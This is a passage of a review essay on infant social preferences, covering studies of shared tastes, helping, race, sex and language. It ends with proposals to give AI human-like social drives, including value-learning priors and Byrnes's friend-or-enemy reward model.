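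Infants would look longer when someone tried the untouched bowl if they only cared about novelty, and longer at the disagreement if they expected the women to agree. For comparison, other infants saw women give opinions about the empty bowls themselves. The researchers also varied whether the women first greeted each other warmly or snubbed each other with folded arms and a "Hmph", and whether they spoke English or Spanish.

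Each row of the table gives the average looking times of 16 infants. Infants in the language experiments were about 11 months old, and the others were about 14 months old.

| What infants learned about the two women | First woman's opinion | Looking at disagreement | Looking at the new item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Liked a food | 8.3 s | 5.7 s |
| Nothing | Liked a bowl | 7.9 s | 9.6 s |
| They greeted each other | Liked a food | 7.6 s | 5.9 s |
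| They greeted each other | Liked a bowl | 7.0 s | 10.0 s |
| They snubbed each other | Liked a food | 8.1 s | 10.6 s |
| Both spoke English | Liked a food | 6.2 s | 4.5 s |
| Both spoke Spanish | Liked a food | 6.3 s | 4.0 s |
| One spoke English, one Spanish | Liked a food | 4.2 s | 6.2 s |
| One spoke English, one Spanish (infants from bilingual homes) | Liked a food | 7.4 s | 5.4 s |
| They snubbed each other | Disliked a food | 10.1 s | 7.4 s |
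| They snubbed each other | Disliked a bowl | 5.7 s | 7.0 s |

Infants expected people to like the same foods unless something set those people apart, such as a snub or a different language. They did not expect even friendly people to like the same bowl. Infants from homes where people spoke only English also expected two women who spoke Spanish to like the same foods. A liking for familiar speech can't explain that result, and Liberman and colleagues studied infants' expectations about other people partly to rule out that explanation.

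When the women had snubbed each other, infants looked longer at the new food. They may simply have had no expectation and found the new food more interesting. A further experiment addressed this by having the second woman like either the same food as the first or the one nobody had eaten. After a snub, infants found it unexpected when the women agreed, although novelty should have drawn them to the untouched food. This suggests that they may expect people who dislike each other to have different tastes.

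When the first woman disliked a food, however, infants expected the second to dislike it too, even after the two had snubbed each other. Liberman and colleagues conclude that infants treat disgust as universal, which would protect them because a food that disgusts one person may be dangerous to everyone. This is plausible, but they tested dislike only with women who had snubbed each other, not with speakers of different languages. Their statement that infants generalise disgust even across different groups therefore goes somewhat further than the experiment.

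These results suggest why an infant might care that a puppet likes crackers. If members of a group eat the same foods, a shared taste in food is a clue that the puppet belongs to the infant's group. This does not explain why infants also favoured a puppet that chose the same colour of mitten as they did, since Liberman and colleagues found that infants do not expect even friends to like the same objects.

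### Women who like what the infant likes

In all the experiments on expectations described so far, the infant was an onlooker. Zehavi Fogiel, Hermes and colleagues (2023), in *Infants' biased individuation of in-group members*, varied whether infants had something in common with the people they watched. They tested 96 one-year-olds, whose average age was just under 12 months. In two of the three conditions, infants chose between a yellow and a green apron and between crackers and peas. They then saw films of two women who shared both of the infant's choices or neither, while an experimenter pointed out the match or mismatch aloud. In the third condition, infants chose between unrelated items, so the women's shirts and foods had no connection with their choices.

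The researchers wanted to know whether infants keep track of similar people as separate individuals. Adults tend to do this for members of their own group while seeing outsiders as much alike. Two new women, who resembled each other and wore the same colour of shirt, took turns coming out from behind a curtain, never together. The curtain then opened to show only one woman, which should have surprised infants who had noticed there were two.

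Infants looked longer at this ending when the shirts matched their own choice of apron than when the shirts did not match or had no connection with it. Other infants, who had seen only one woman come and go, showed no such difference, so a liking for women in a favourite colour does not alone explain the result. Infants responded the same way to women with the opposite tastes as to women whose tastes were unrelated to the infants' own. Zehavi Fogiel and colleagues take this to mean that in-group membership increases infants' attention to individuals and that out-group membership does not reduce it.

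The result may have a simpler explanation. The women behind the curtain had expressed no opinion about food, and only their shirts linked them to the infant. An infant who likes yellow may watch women in yellow more closely and so notice that there are two of them, without thinking of them as members of its own group. The evidence is also modest, since only 16 infants saw each version of the show, the key comparison gave a p value of 0.037, and the team excluded 51 of the 147 infants it tested.

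When the researchers offered the aprons again at the end, 96 of 109 infants picked the colour they had chosen at the start. This incidental result bears on the doubts about whether infants' choices reflect real tastes, because the preference was much steadier than the one infants showed for red or purple Cheerios. The researchers analysed only those 96 infants, but the effect remained when the other 13 were included.

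### Help as a sign of a relationship

An onlooker who sees one act of help could infer a disposition, meaning a tendency to help people in general, or a relationship between the helper and the person helped. For example, someone who helps a friend move house may do nothing for a stranger. Researchers who study helpers and hinderers have often assumed that infants make the first inference and like the helper because they think it is a good character.

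Pepe, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, tested which inference infants make. They preregistered four experiments and ran them over video calls, each with 52 infants aged 14 and 15 months. Infants first watched a yellow ball with eyes struggle to push a boulder up a hill. One character helped push the boulder to the top, and another pushed it back down. In a new scene, a wall blocked the ball's way to a platform, and both the former helper and the former hinderer moved the wall aside.

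Infants looked for 20.9 seconds on average when the hinderer moved the wall and 17.2 seconds when the helper did. The effect size, *d*, which measures this difference relative to how much looking times vary, was 0.45. The infants had apparently learned something about the two characters that carried over to a new problem. They probably weren't matching movements, since pushing a wall aside looks very different from pushing a ball uphill.

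Both inferences predict that result, but they make different predictions about a stranger. In the second experiment, the stranger was a lavender cone, which took the ball's place in front of the wall. If infants thought the helper was kind and the hinderer unkind, they should again have been surprised when the hinderer helped. But they looked for about the same time in both cases, 19.4 seconds when the hinderer helped and 19.6 seconds when the helper did. One significant result and one null result can easily differ by chance, so Pepe and colleagues compared the two experiments directly and found that the results differed reliably (p of about 0.03).

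The infants might have attributed dispositions to the characters and then become confused when the target changed, because a new face and a new goal appeared together. Pepe and colleagues therefore looked for an expectation that only relationships could explain.

Pepe and colleagues next placed the helper between a character it had helped before and a new one, with a wall blocking each. They predicted that infants would be surprised when it helped the new character, but allowed in advance that infants might have no expectation. Infants showed no such surprise, looking for 18.3 seconds when it helped its old partner and 18.0 seconds when it helped the new character. They suggest that the earlier help didn't show whether the helper cared even more about another character, so either choice would have given infants new information. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the relationship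 account harder to refute.

The fourth experiment let infants compare the helper's partners. A helper looked down into three alleys, in which characters A, B and C each tried to reach a ball. When A was alone, the helper helped A. When A and B were both present, it helped B, and when B and C were both present, it helped C. After infants had seen each of these events three times, A and C appeared together for the first time. Infants looked for 8.7 seconds when the helper chose A and 7.4 seconds when it chose C (*d* = 0.37).

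Pepe and colleagues conclude that infants ranked three characters, A, B and C, by how much the helper cared for them. If the helper prefers C to B and B to A, it should also prefer C to A. The helper had helped each character three times, so infants could not have ranked them simply by counting acts of help.

The infants could have taken another shortcut, however. The helper chose C every time it appeared but passed over A in three of its six appearances. An infant who remembered only that the helper never passes over C would expect it to choose C, without using B to link A and C. A chain of five characters would remove this shortcut, because the helper would have chosen and passed over the second and fourth characters equally often. Even if the infants didn't infer a true ranking, though, they expected the helper to treat characters differently, which a general disposition to help would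 give them no reason to expect.

### Why an infant might prefer a thief

The relationship account could explain why infants in the 2013 harm study preferred a dog that stole from a rabbit with different tastes. If infants take help as evidence of a relationship, the dog that returned the rabbit's ball appears to be on the rabbit's side. An infant who dislikes the rabbit then has a reason to avoid that dog and favour the thief, which seems to share that dislike. If infants had instead taken help as evidence of good character, they should have liked the dog that returned the ball, whoever owned it.

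The dog would also be less alarming to an infant who thinks it stole because of its relationship with the rabbit, since that infant would expect trouble only between those two. If the infant instead thought the dog was disposed to steal, it would expect the dog to steal from others, including the infant.

This supports an assumption behind the alliance explanation of the harm study, that infants treat help and harm as signs of how characters feel about each other. Pepe, Woo and colleagues' earlier report of their first two experiments, *Helping and hindering guide infants' expectations about future behavior*, cites the harm study as evidence that a preference for helpers depends on context. Similarly, the 2026 paper notes that adults usually like kind people, but that this preference can reverse when they judge someone by how that person treats the adults' own rivals.

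The account might also help explain why many infants show no preference for helpers, as in the null result of ManyBabies 4. An infant who has just met a climber has little stake in who the climber's friends are. But because the account predicts a preference when infants have a stake in the target, and perhaps none when they don't, it can fit most results unless researchers measure that stake beforehand.

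Looking for an ally is a less sinister motive than wanting the rabbit to suffer, but an infant who picks its friends this way would still be drawn to those who mistreat the people it dislikes.

Pepe and colleagues did not test this chain of reasoning as a whole. Their infants had no reason to like or dislike the ball on the hill, and the researchers measured expectations, not choices. The first experiment also had no neutral character, so we can't tell whether infants expected more help from the helper, less from the hinderer, or both. The explanation of the harm study depends on how infants respond to the hinderer, because it requires them to take a theft as a sign of a bad relationship. The fourth experiment can't settle this because it included only help. Pepe and colleagues' infants were the right age to compare with the older infants in the harm study, who were 14 months old, but nobody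 has run these experiments with nine-month-olds.

### Evidence that infants also judge character

Zeng, Gill and Sommerville (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Infants make moral character inferences in multi-agent social interactions*, published two months before the article by Pepe and colleagues. They showed infants aged 12 to 24 months an aggressor that chased and hit a victim until a protector moved between them. In another version, a bystander kept away from the fight and left. One of these characters then divided four strawberries between two newcomers, either equally or three to one.

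The protector had no relationship with the newcomers, so if infants still expected it to be fair to them, they must have inferred something about the protector itself. Zeng and colleagues tested 32 infants for each role, including a control in which the characters moved at random, then repeated two of the roles with 48 infants each.

| Who divided the strawberries | Looking at the equal split | Looking at the unequal split |
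|---|---|---|
| Protector | 10.7 s | 16.2 s |
| Victim | 9.5 s | 13.5 s |
| Random mover | 10.6 s | 14.0 s |
| Bystander | 9.9 s | 8.6 s |
| Aggressor | 13.4 s | 9.3 s |
| Protector, repeated | 9.1 s | 11.8 s |
| Aggressor, repeated | 13.1 s | 12.0 s |

In both experiments, infants looked reliably longer when the protector was unfair. In the first, they also looked longer when the aggressor was fair, as though they expected it to be unfair. The second experiment did not replicate this result. Average looking time was still longer for the aggressor's equal split, but slightly more infants looked longer at its unequal split.

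The results are weak evidence that infants saw the protector as good. Infants generally expect anyone to share equally, and their response to the protector did not differ reliably from their response to a character that had moved randomly. They may have learned nothing about the protector and applied their usual expectation. The evidence about the aggressor is stronger, because seeing it hit someone removed or reversed that expectation. Infants also stopped expecting equal sharing from the bystander, although it had harmed nobody.

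Earlier studies found much the same asymmetry. In *Do Infants Attribute Moral Traits?*, 14-month-olds expected a helper to share fairly but had no expectation about how a hinderer would share. *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants* describes a similar result at 10 months. Zeng and colleagues also cite an experiment in which infants aged 14 to 26 months were surprised when a character that had shared unfairly later helped someone, but had no expectation about whether a fair sharer would help. Infants in these studies seem more ready to think worse of a wrongdoer than to think better of someone kind.

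Pepe and colleagues interpret the earlier fairness studies differently. They suggest that infants may assume whoever hands out resources is a leader or caregiver, and may doubt that a character with bad relationships holds such a position. This would explain why infants stop expecting fairness from a hinderer, even if they don't think the hinderer is bad in general. The idea is untested and seems less direct than the explanation that infants judge the hinderer's character. However, Pepe and colleagues' second experiment provides some evidence against a general judgment of bad character, since infants were not surprised when a hinderer helped a stranger.

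The two 2026 papers do not strictly contradict each other, because their experiments used different acts. Pepe and colleagues suggest that hitting someone may reveal more about character than blocking a path does. Fairness may also seem more like a trait than helping does, since a fair person has to set relationships aside. The helper on the hill helped only one character, so an adult might well have suspected that the two were friends too. Infants who saw someone help many different characters might infer that the helper is kind.

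If infants judge character, their choice of the thief in the harm study is harder to explain as a search for allies, because a dog that steals should look like a bad ally. Researchers could test how infants judge the thief by having it hand out strawberries to two newcomers. Infants might expect the dog to be fair if it had robbed a rabbit with different tastes from theirs, but not if the rabbit shared their tastes. That result would mean their partiality also affects whom they consider good.

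## Comparisons between infants raised in different surroundings

The experiments on tastes and groups mostly tested infants with similar upbringings, so they reveal little about how much of this partiality is inherited. Comparing infants who grow up among different people is more informative. If infants inherit a liking for people like themselves, it should appear wherever they live. If they instead come to favour whatever they see and hear most, their preferences should vary with their surroundings, as they did when infants in Boston and Paris favoured different speakers.

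For most infants, the two ideas predict the same thing because their parents and neighbours resemble them. Infants who live among people who look different from them can help researchers distinguish between the ideas. Psychologists have compared infants raised in different surroundings mainly by using photographs of faces.

### Own-race faces

In *Three-month-olds, but not newborns, prefer own-race faces*, Kelly, Quinn and colleagues (2005) tested 64 White newborns and 64 White three-month-olds in Sheffield. At each age, 48 infants saw White faces paired with African, Middle Eastern or Asian ones. The newborns, about three days old on average, spent 49.7% of their looking time on the White faces. The three-month-olds spent 58.8%, a preference that chance alone would produce in about one in 7,000 such experiments. The three-month-olds' mothers reported that their infants had had little or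 no contact with people of other races.

The infants preferred White faces to Asian faces about as strongly as they preferred them to African faces. The African faces were darker than the White ones, but the Asian faces were almost exactly as bright, so brightness doesn't explain the preference. Kelly and colleagues conclude that infants learn to tell ethnic groups apart and to favour their own within their first three months.

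The difference in age doesn't prove this, however. Newborns may not have seen the difference between the faces, although Kelly and colleagues point out that newborns can tell two White faces apart. An inherited preference could also take three months to mature.

*Nature and Nurture in Own-Race Face Processing* (Bar-Haim, Ziv and colleagues, 2006) compared three groups of three-month-olds. White infants in Israel looked longer at White faces, and Ethiopian infants in Ethiopia looked longer at African faces, so White faces are not simply more eye-catching to all infants. Infants from Ethiopian families in Israel, who often saw both Ethiopian and Israeli adults, looked equally long at both kinds of face. Since they were the same race as the infants in Ethiopia, the difference between these two groups probably came from the people around them.

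Elizabeth Spelke, one of the researchers behind the language experiments, offered two interpretations of this result in Edge's *The Baby Lab* (2006). Babies might become wary of others only if they grow up in an isolated environment. Or they might have an instinct to favour people who look like their parents, which being around more varied people can counteract. Equal looking is consistent with both interpretations. Even the instinct would depend on learning, because a baby has to learn what its parents look like.

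Other comparisons also give little support to an inborn preference for one's own race. Singarajah and colleagues (2017) cite a study by Gaither, Pauker and Johnson (2012) in which biracial infants did not look longer at own-race faces. *Gendered race* reports no reliable difference in face preferences between 33 infants of White mothers and 31 infants of Asian, Hispanic, Black or Middle Eastern mothers. With groups of that size, the study could have missed a modest difference, but probably not a large one.

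### Women's and men's faces

The sex of a face allows a cleaner test than its race, because about half of infants differ in sex from their main caregiver. Quinn, Yahr and colleagues (2002), in *Representation of the gender of human faces by infants*, showed pairs of men's and women's faces to 16 infants aged three to four months, all with a female main caregiver. The infants spent 64.1% of their looking time on the women's faces. Another 16 infants saw the faces without hair and spent 61.2% of their looking time on the women's. The preference disappeared when the hairless faces were upside down, so it probably depended on recognising them as faces. Hair may matter more than these results suggest, since the preference also disappeared in later tests that used other photographs and cropped out the hairline.

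Quinn and colleagues then looked for infants whose main caregiver was their father. They found only six in several years, and these infants spent 58.9% of their looking time on men's faces. With so few infants, that preference is significant only on a one-tailed test (the two-tailed p value is about 0.08). The difference between these infants and those raised by women is much clearer (p < 0.001). Families in which the father does most of the care may differ in other ways, but it is hard to think of a difference that would lead a baby to look longer at men's faces.

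Each group raised by women included about eight boys, and Quinn and colleagues found no difference between boys and girls in any of their experiments. The boys seem to have looked longer at the kind of face they knew best, whereas an inherited liking for faces like their own should have made them look longer at men.

Infants' learning from their caregivers appears to be quite specific. In *Asian infants show preference for own-race but not other-race female faces*, infants aged three to nine months spent 57% of their looking time on women's faces when the faces were Asian, but only 46% when the faces were of another race. Seeing many Asian women had not given them a general preference for women.

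### Attention is not evaluation

Three-month-olds' preference for looking at faces of their own race doesn't last, so it is weak evidence that they like people of their own race better. Quinn, Lee and Pascalis (2019) report in *Face Processing in Infancy and Beyond* that, in studies of White infants and of Chinese infants, the preference had gone by six months, and by nine months both groups looked longer at other-race faces. The early preference is not entirely reliable either. *Modeling Infant i's Look on Trial t* followed infants over time and found no significant preference at three months, then longer looking at other-race faces at six and nine months.

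Within half a year, these babies went from looking longer at faces of their own race to looking longer at faces of other races. Quinn, Lee and Pascalis suggest explanations that don't require the infants to think better or worse of anyone. Older infants may take in a familiar kind of face so quickly that they have attention left for an unfamiliar one, or they may be more drawn to what is new. Faces of a kind they rarely see may also stand out.

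*Mapping Research on Early Ethnic-Racial Awareness Development Among Infants and Toddlers* (Eddie, Vallotton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 168 studies of children under three, of which 144 included people who shared the children's race or language. In 133 of those, the children could tell these people from others. Children paid more attention to the familiar group in 100 studies and to the unfamiliar group in 17. In another 18, they told the two groups apart without favouring either. The last three counts add up to more than 133 because the categories overlap slightly.

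The count of 100 to 17 shows that infants commonly attend to the familiar, but not that they favor it. Of the 168 studies, 134 measured only where and how long children looked, and only 14 let them choose an object. Most of the studies tested White infants in Western countries. The review combines studies of race with studies of language, and newborns with toddlers, so its totals can't show the change between three and nine months.

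The coding has another problem. Eddie and colleagues list nine studies in which children did not show that they could tell people apart, but these include experiments where children chose equally between a Black and a White woman. Those children could have seen the difference and not cared about it.

### Toys from a Black woman and a White woman

Kinzler and Spelke (2011), in *Do infants show social preferences for people differing in race?*, reused the toy test from the language experiments to see whether race affects whom infants want to interact with. Two women on film, one Black and one White, offered White ten-month-olds identical toys. In half the sessions, the women first spoke to the infant in its own language, and in the others they stayed silent. The researchers also gave toddlers the "present" test and asked older children whom they would like as a friend.

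| Children | Task | Favoured the White woman | Favoured the Black woman | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 ten-month-olds | Taking toys | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| 24 two-and-a-half-year-olds | Giving presents | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 12 five- and six-year-olds | Choosing a friend | 10 | 2 | – |

Infants and toddlers showed no preference for their own race, although children of the same ages had favoured speakers of their own language. The samples were small, but the infants' result is still informative. Of the 17 infants who favoured one woman, six favoured the White one. If the true rate were 65%, only about 1% of samples would have a count that low. Toddlers might have given one present to each woman to be fair, but their first presents also split almost evenly, 11 to 12.

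The main weakness is that the films showed only one woman of each race. If babies found this particular Black woman more appealing, that could have cancelled out a preference for White people. The language experiments dealt with this problem by testing infants in both Boston and Paris. The equivalent here would have been to show the same films to infants from a mostly Black community, but Kinzler and Spelke tested only White children.

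Using women to offer the toys may also have made a preference harder to find. Ziv (2012), in *An Examination of the Own-Race Preference in Infancy*, found in three experiments that White three-month-olds looked longer at own-race faces only when the faces were men's. An earlier study by Bar-Haim, Ziv and colleagues found no such difference between men's and women's faces. Still, an experiment in which men offer the toys would be worth doing.

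Some evidence suggests that race has meaning for infants before age two. Quinn, Lee and Pascalis cite a 1980 study in which infants aged 8 to 17 months were less likely to approach strangers of another race. They also describe an experiment that alternated faces with happy or sad music. Nine-month-olds paid attention longer when own-race faces came with happy music or other-race faces with sad music, and the researchers inferred that these pairings felt right to the infants.

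That inference is shaky. In their experiments on French and English speakers, Pun and colleagues assumed that infants get bored sooner when two things go together. Under that assumption, the music experiment would mean that infants link their own race with sadness. The procedures differ, and matching sights and sounds may well hold infants' attention, but a result that reverses when the researcher's assumption changes is not strong evidence of what infants feel.

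In one learning experiment, seven-month-olds watched a woman of their own or another race look toward one corner of a screen, where an animal might then appear. When she always looked at the right corner, infants learned to follow her gaze whatever her race. When she was right only a quarter of the time, no better than chance, they didn't follow it. When she was right half the time, they were more likely to follow her gaze if she was of their own race. This resembles a prior that familiar-looking people are reliable, since it affected infants' behaviour only when the evidence was mixed.

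### An inborn liking for similar people

Researchers have three broad explanations for these preferences. One is that infants are born liking those who resemble them. The best evidence for this is Wynn's finding that infants favoured a puppet that had chosen the same colour of mitten as they had. The infants had made their choice only a few minutes earlier, so long exposure can't easily explain the preference.

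However, this evidence comes from one laboratory, and an independent attempt to replicate its similar result with food failed. The face studies also fit the account poorly. Newborns showed no preference for their own race, Ethiopian infants in Israel showed none at three months, and boys raised by women preferred to look at women.

A defender could reply that the inborn liking is for shared tastes rather than shared looks, since an infant can notice what it enjoys long before it knows what its own face looks like. That is a fair reply, but the account then has to rely on the puppet experiments alone.

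### Learning to favour the familiar

The second account is that infants have no special interest in similarity and learn to favour what they meet often. Their experience is lopsided enough to produce such preferences. Quinn, Lee and Pascalis report that cameras mounted on the heads of infants in Toronto recorded own-race faces 96% of the time and women's faces 70% of the time. The strongest support comes from the Ethiopian infants in Israel and the infants raised by their fathers, because their preferences differed in line with their experience.

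*A Mechanistic Approach to Cross-Domain Perceptual Narrowing* describes how three-month-olds can tell apart individual faces from several races, while nine-month-olds can do so only for faces of their own race. Infants similarly lose the ability to hear differences between foreign speech sounds. Practice can prevent the loss for faces. In a study that Quinn, Lee and Pascalis describe, parents showed White infants picture books of named Asian faces between six and nine months of age, and these infants could still tell new Asian faces apart at nine months.

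Ordinary learning might produce something like an out-group. White nine-month-olds seem to put African and Asian faces into a single category that excludes White faces, while six-month-olds treat African and Asian faces as two separate categories. When researchers trained a computer model on White, African and Asian faces in a ratio of 8 to 1 to 1, its representations of African and Asian faces also moved closer together. Sorting faces into "familiar" and "other" may therefore not require an explicit rule about groups.

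This account has a harder time explaining why language affected whose toys infants took but race did not, since both are highly familiar to a White infant in Boston. Language may matter more because infants learn it earlier. They begin to hear speech in the womb and prefer their native language from birth, while the preference for own-race faces takes about three months to appear. But by ten months, infants have had plenty of time to develop both preferences. Another possible explanation, which Begus and colleagues propose, is that a native speaker is a better source of information. That is plausible, but it means that infants are responding to usefulness as well as familiarity.

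Mere exposure may not be enough to change older children's attitudes, either. Quinn, Lee and Pascalis report that preschoolers' racial bias fell when they learned to recognise people of another race as individuals with different names, and that the reduction could last for eight weeks. Just seeing the faces had no such effect. After watching a friendly film of a Black man and a White man, Ziv's infants still looked longer at the White man, but they looked at the Black man more than infants who had not seen the film did, so a few minutes' experience had made some difference.

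### An inherited rule with learned content

A third possibility is that infants inherit a rule for sorting people and learn the details from experience, just as a duckling inherits a tendency to follow something but has to learn what to follow. An infant's rule might be to favour people who talk like its caregivers. An AI system with a copy of that rule would form its in-group from its own experience too.

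Language shows why the distinction between rule and content is necessary, because children have to learn their native language. A baby born to French speakers and adopted by a family in Boston will learn English as easily as any other child there. If the baby favours the speech it has heard most, it might prefer French at first, because it heard French before birth, and English later. Its genes can't specify either language, because languages change far faster than genes do.

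The best evidence for an inherited sorting rule is that infants and children seem to care about some differences between people more than others. Race and language both mark social groups today, but language affects children's choices earlier. Kinzler and Spelke also cite an experiment in which White five-year-olds preferred a Black child with a native accent to a White child with a foreign one. In another experiment, three-year-olds chose objects based on the sex and age of the people who endorsed them, but not their race. General familiarity does not obviously explain these priorities.

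Under this account, race might start to matter to children when they notice that their society divides people by it. That would explain why the White children in Kinzler and Spelke's experiments showed no preference at two and a half but a strong one at five. Other explanations are possible, since children also learn a great deal about their parents' attitudes in those years.

Infants do not readily remember who speaks which language. This is a problem for the account, because an infant who forgets this would have little use for a rule that sorts people by language. In *How Do Similarity Cues Shape Children's Social Preference Inferences?*, Choi and Cooley (2026) also found a surprising limit in much older children. They showed three women to 48 English-speaking children aged four to eight. Two of the women spoke the same foreign language, either German or Mandarin. When asked whom one of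 the women would like to play with, the children did not reliably pick the woman who spoke the same language. Other children did expect women who made the same movements to like playing together.

The rule may apply only to the child's own language. Choi and Cooley cite an experiment in which nine-month-olds from English-speaking homes expected two English speakers to get on well but had no such expectation about two Spanish speakers. However, Liberman and colleagues found that similar infants expected two Spanish speakers to share tastes in food. If researchers can narrow or widen the rule to fit each result, it explains less than it seems to.

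The inherited sorting rule and general learning predict different preferences when two features are equally familiar. Suppose everyone an infant meets for several months has a local accent and wears a blue hat. General learning predicts that the infant will then favour strangers with either feature, if it notices both equally well. The inherited rule predicts that the accent will matter more. Nobody has run quite this experiment, but the comparison of race with language is a rough version of it and supports the inherited rule. That support is tentative because the evidence on race comes from so few filmed women.

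### Evolutionary hypotheses

There are several hypotheses about why evolution might have produced such tendencies. The simplest is that familiar things are, on average, safer than unknown ones. An animal that has survived among certain companions has some evidence that they are harmless. This would favour a general preference for the familiar, which wouldn't require any interest in groups.

Kinzler and Spelke take a more specific hypothesis from Robert Kurzban, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, that people evolved to keep track of alliances. Before long-distance migration, neighbouring groups would have looked much alike but could have spoken with different accents, so accent would have been a useful sign of group membership and race would not. The hypothesis fits the results with toys and friends, but those results don't show that alliances were the reason, because infants would have had good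 cause to learn from native speakers even if rival groups had never existed.

Ziv considers the "outgroup male target" hypothesis of Carlos Navarrete and colleagues, which holds that people evolved to react most negatively to men from other groups because those men posed the greatest danger in ancestral conflicts. This could explain why the infants in Ziv's study looked longer at White faces only when the faces were men's. To test it, Ziv showed infants faces with averted eyes, which adults find less threatening. The infants still looked longer at the White men, so either threat was not the reason or averting the eyes did not make the faces less threatening to three-month-olds. This explanation also assumes that infants look away from what alarms them. Babies often do this when a stranger approaches, but they may not do it with a photograph.

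## Proposals to build human-like social drives into AI

Some researchers want to give AI human-like social leanings so that it will care about people, but they disagree about where to build these leanings in. A value learner's prior could encode them, so that the learner starts with some idea of what people want. The reward function could include them, so that the AI's own wants grow from something like human instincts. Or training could aim directly at a caring disposition, whatever mechanism produces it. This choice affects whether an AI would share human partiality or only know that people have it.

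### Priors about what people value

In their 2016 paper *Mammalian Value Systems*, Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay suggested that AI researchers could learn about human values from the emotional systems that all mammals share. They drew on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who identified seven such systems: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic and play. Sarma and Hay informally divided human values into this mammalian inheritance, human powers of thought, and thousands of years of culture. An AI system that learns human values would have less to infer from people's behaviour if it started with information about this inheritance.

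Panksepp's list includes rage as well as care, but a prior about people does not have to make an AI resemble them. An AI that expects people to get angry when someone takes their things need not get angry itself. Human partiality could still affect the AI's behavior if the AI tries to give people what they want and some of them want others to lose.

Two years later Sarma and Hay, with Adam Safron, proposed systematically replicating the findings about human values that AI designers might rely on. Their programme does not seem to have been carried out. But ManyBabies 4 has since run the kind of test they wanted on the sort of finding they had in mind, infants' preference for helpers, and got a null result.

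Max Kleiman-Weiner, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum made a more mathematical proposal in *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (2017). They modelled how a child might learn how much to value different people's welfare. In a simplified version of their model, each person values an outcome by multiplying each individual's gain by a welfare weight and adding the results. The learner uses Bayes' rule to infer these weights from people's choices.

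Suppose Anna gives up two sweets so that her brother can have five, but won't do the same for a stranger. If *w* is the weight she puts on the other child's sweets, giving is worthwhile when 5*w* is more than 2, so *w* is above 0.4 for her brother and below 0.4 for the stranger. Besides a weight for each person, the learner infers general principles, such as how much kin count and how much everyone counts, so it can predict how Anna would treat a cousin who wasn't in its data.

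A learner that can infer Anna's values still needs a way to set its own, so Kleiman-Weiner and his colleagues gave it two further aims: to bring its weights closer to those of the people it is attached to, and to make its principles consistent with its attachments. These aims can conflict. A learner attached only to its family will copy the family's values, including any indifference to outsiders. But if it becomes attached to one outsider, it can restore consistency by giving more weight to that person's whole group.

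In 2018 Richard Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and others applied a related model to the Moral Machine, a website that asks people whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. They showed that the model could infer individual and group values from a limited number of answers. This helps describe people's moral choices, but an engineer would still have to decide whether a car should act on them.

### How genes might reach a learned idea

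In Steve Byrnes's theory, the steering subsystem is the inherited part of the brain that issues rewards. He wants to work out the rules by which it produces compassion, and then write an edited version of them into the reward function of a future AI that learns as the brain does.

His theory first has to explain how genes could reward compassion. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), he points out that the cortex builds its concepts during a person's life, so genes can't specify in advance which neurons will represent a particular friend, or the thought that this friend is unhappy. Yet that thought must somehow reach the inherited circuits that make it feel bad.

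*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) proposes that the brainstem contains crude inherited detectors for other people, which respond to cues such as faces, voices and ways of walking. When one of them fires, it switches on a signal that marks the current thought as being about another person. Other parts of the brain learn which thoughts tend to accompany that signal, so the thought of an absent friend can switch it on too. People come to fear an unseen spider in much the same way, after reacting to spiders they could see.

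The steering subsystem also needs information about what the other person feels. Over a lifetime, the brain learns to connect its idea of distress with its own bodily distress. Byrnes suggests that when the "another person" signal comes on, the brain briefly stops attending to its own body. If the idea of distress is active in that fraction of a second, the steering subsystem can treat it as the other person's distress. He calls this a transient empathetic simulation.

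Despite its name, this process need not lead to kindness. Byrnes thinks it is also involved in spite and in pleasure at a rival's misfortune, because someone has to register another person's suffering to enjoy it.

### The friend-or-enemy setting

The response then depends on what Byrnes calls the "friend (+) vs enemy (–)" parameter. If it is positive, another person's apparent pleasure is rewarding and their displeasure is unpleasant, and if it is negative, both effects reverse. The strength of the response also depends on arousal, which reflects how important the encounter seems. For example, a boss's mood may affect an employee more than a neighbour's does, even if the employee likes both equally.

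A rough formula for the circuit is

reward = *s* × *a* × *f*,

where *s* is the friend-or-enemy setting, *a* is arousal and *f* is how the other person seems to feel. Suppose a colleague burns his hand, which you register as a feeling of −10. If he is a friend, with a setting of +1, and arousal is 0.5, your reward is −5. You feel bad and fetch cold water. The next week he takes credit for your work, and your setting for him drops to −1. If he then burns his hand again, you register the same −10, but your reward is now +5.

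You understand his pain equally well both times. Learning more about how much burns hurt would not restore your sympathy, and would even increase your reward. In this formula, *s* × *a* acts as a welfare weight, so a negative setting makes the weight negative, which could explain why 14-month-olds favoured a thief who robbed a rabbit with different tastes.

The circuit also responds strongly to eye contact, and someone who is looking at you is usually thinking about you. If they are pleased at that moment, it is often because they enjoy your company or approve of something you did. A circuit that rewards you for a friend's happiness can therefore also make you want to be liked. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the circuit's output into four rewards.

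| Setting | Other person is not thinking about you | Other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: you want them to be happy and not to suffer | Approval: you want them to like and admire you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: you want them to suffer and not to be happy | Provocation: you want to pick a fight with them |

Byrnes says less about what determines the setting. He suggests that people become friends in this sense if thinking about them coincides with good experiences, such as being fed when hungry. Those who resemble them may become friends in this sense too. If so, an infant could favour speakers of its native language without any specific instinct about language, because they sound like the people who feed and comfort it. Infants might also favour a puppet that enjoys crackers because they have pleasant associations with crackers.

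The setting complicates the distinction between a prior and a reward function. Under this theory, people inherit the rule that an enemy's suffering is rewarding, and evidence cannot revise it, but experience can change who counts as an enemy. Byrnes also sketches how a young child might stop fearing a stranger. The child's brainstem reacts with alarm to an unfamiliar adult by default, but if the adult stays and plays and nothing bad happens, the child learns to expect safety, and that expectation overrides the alarm.

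Byrnes is confident about the division between learning and steering, but calls his examples of specific social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". He cites experiments in which rats helped other rats. In one, rats freed trapped rats only if they felt friendly towards them. He acknowledges that simpler mechanisms could explain those results, such as rats finding another rat's happy squeak rewarding. He found no evidence either way on whether rats plan to harm rats they dislike.

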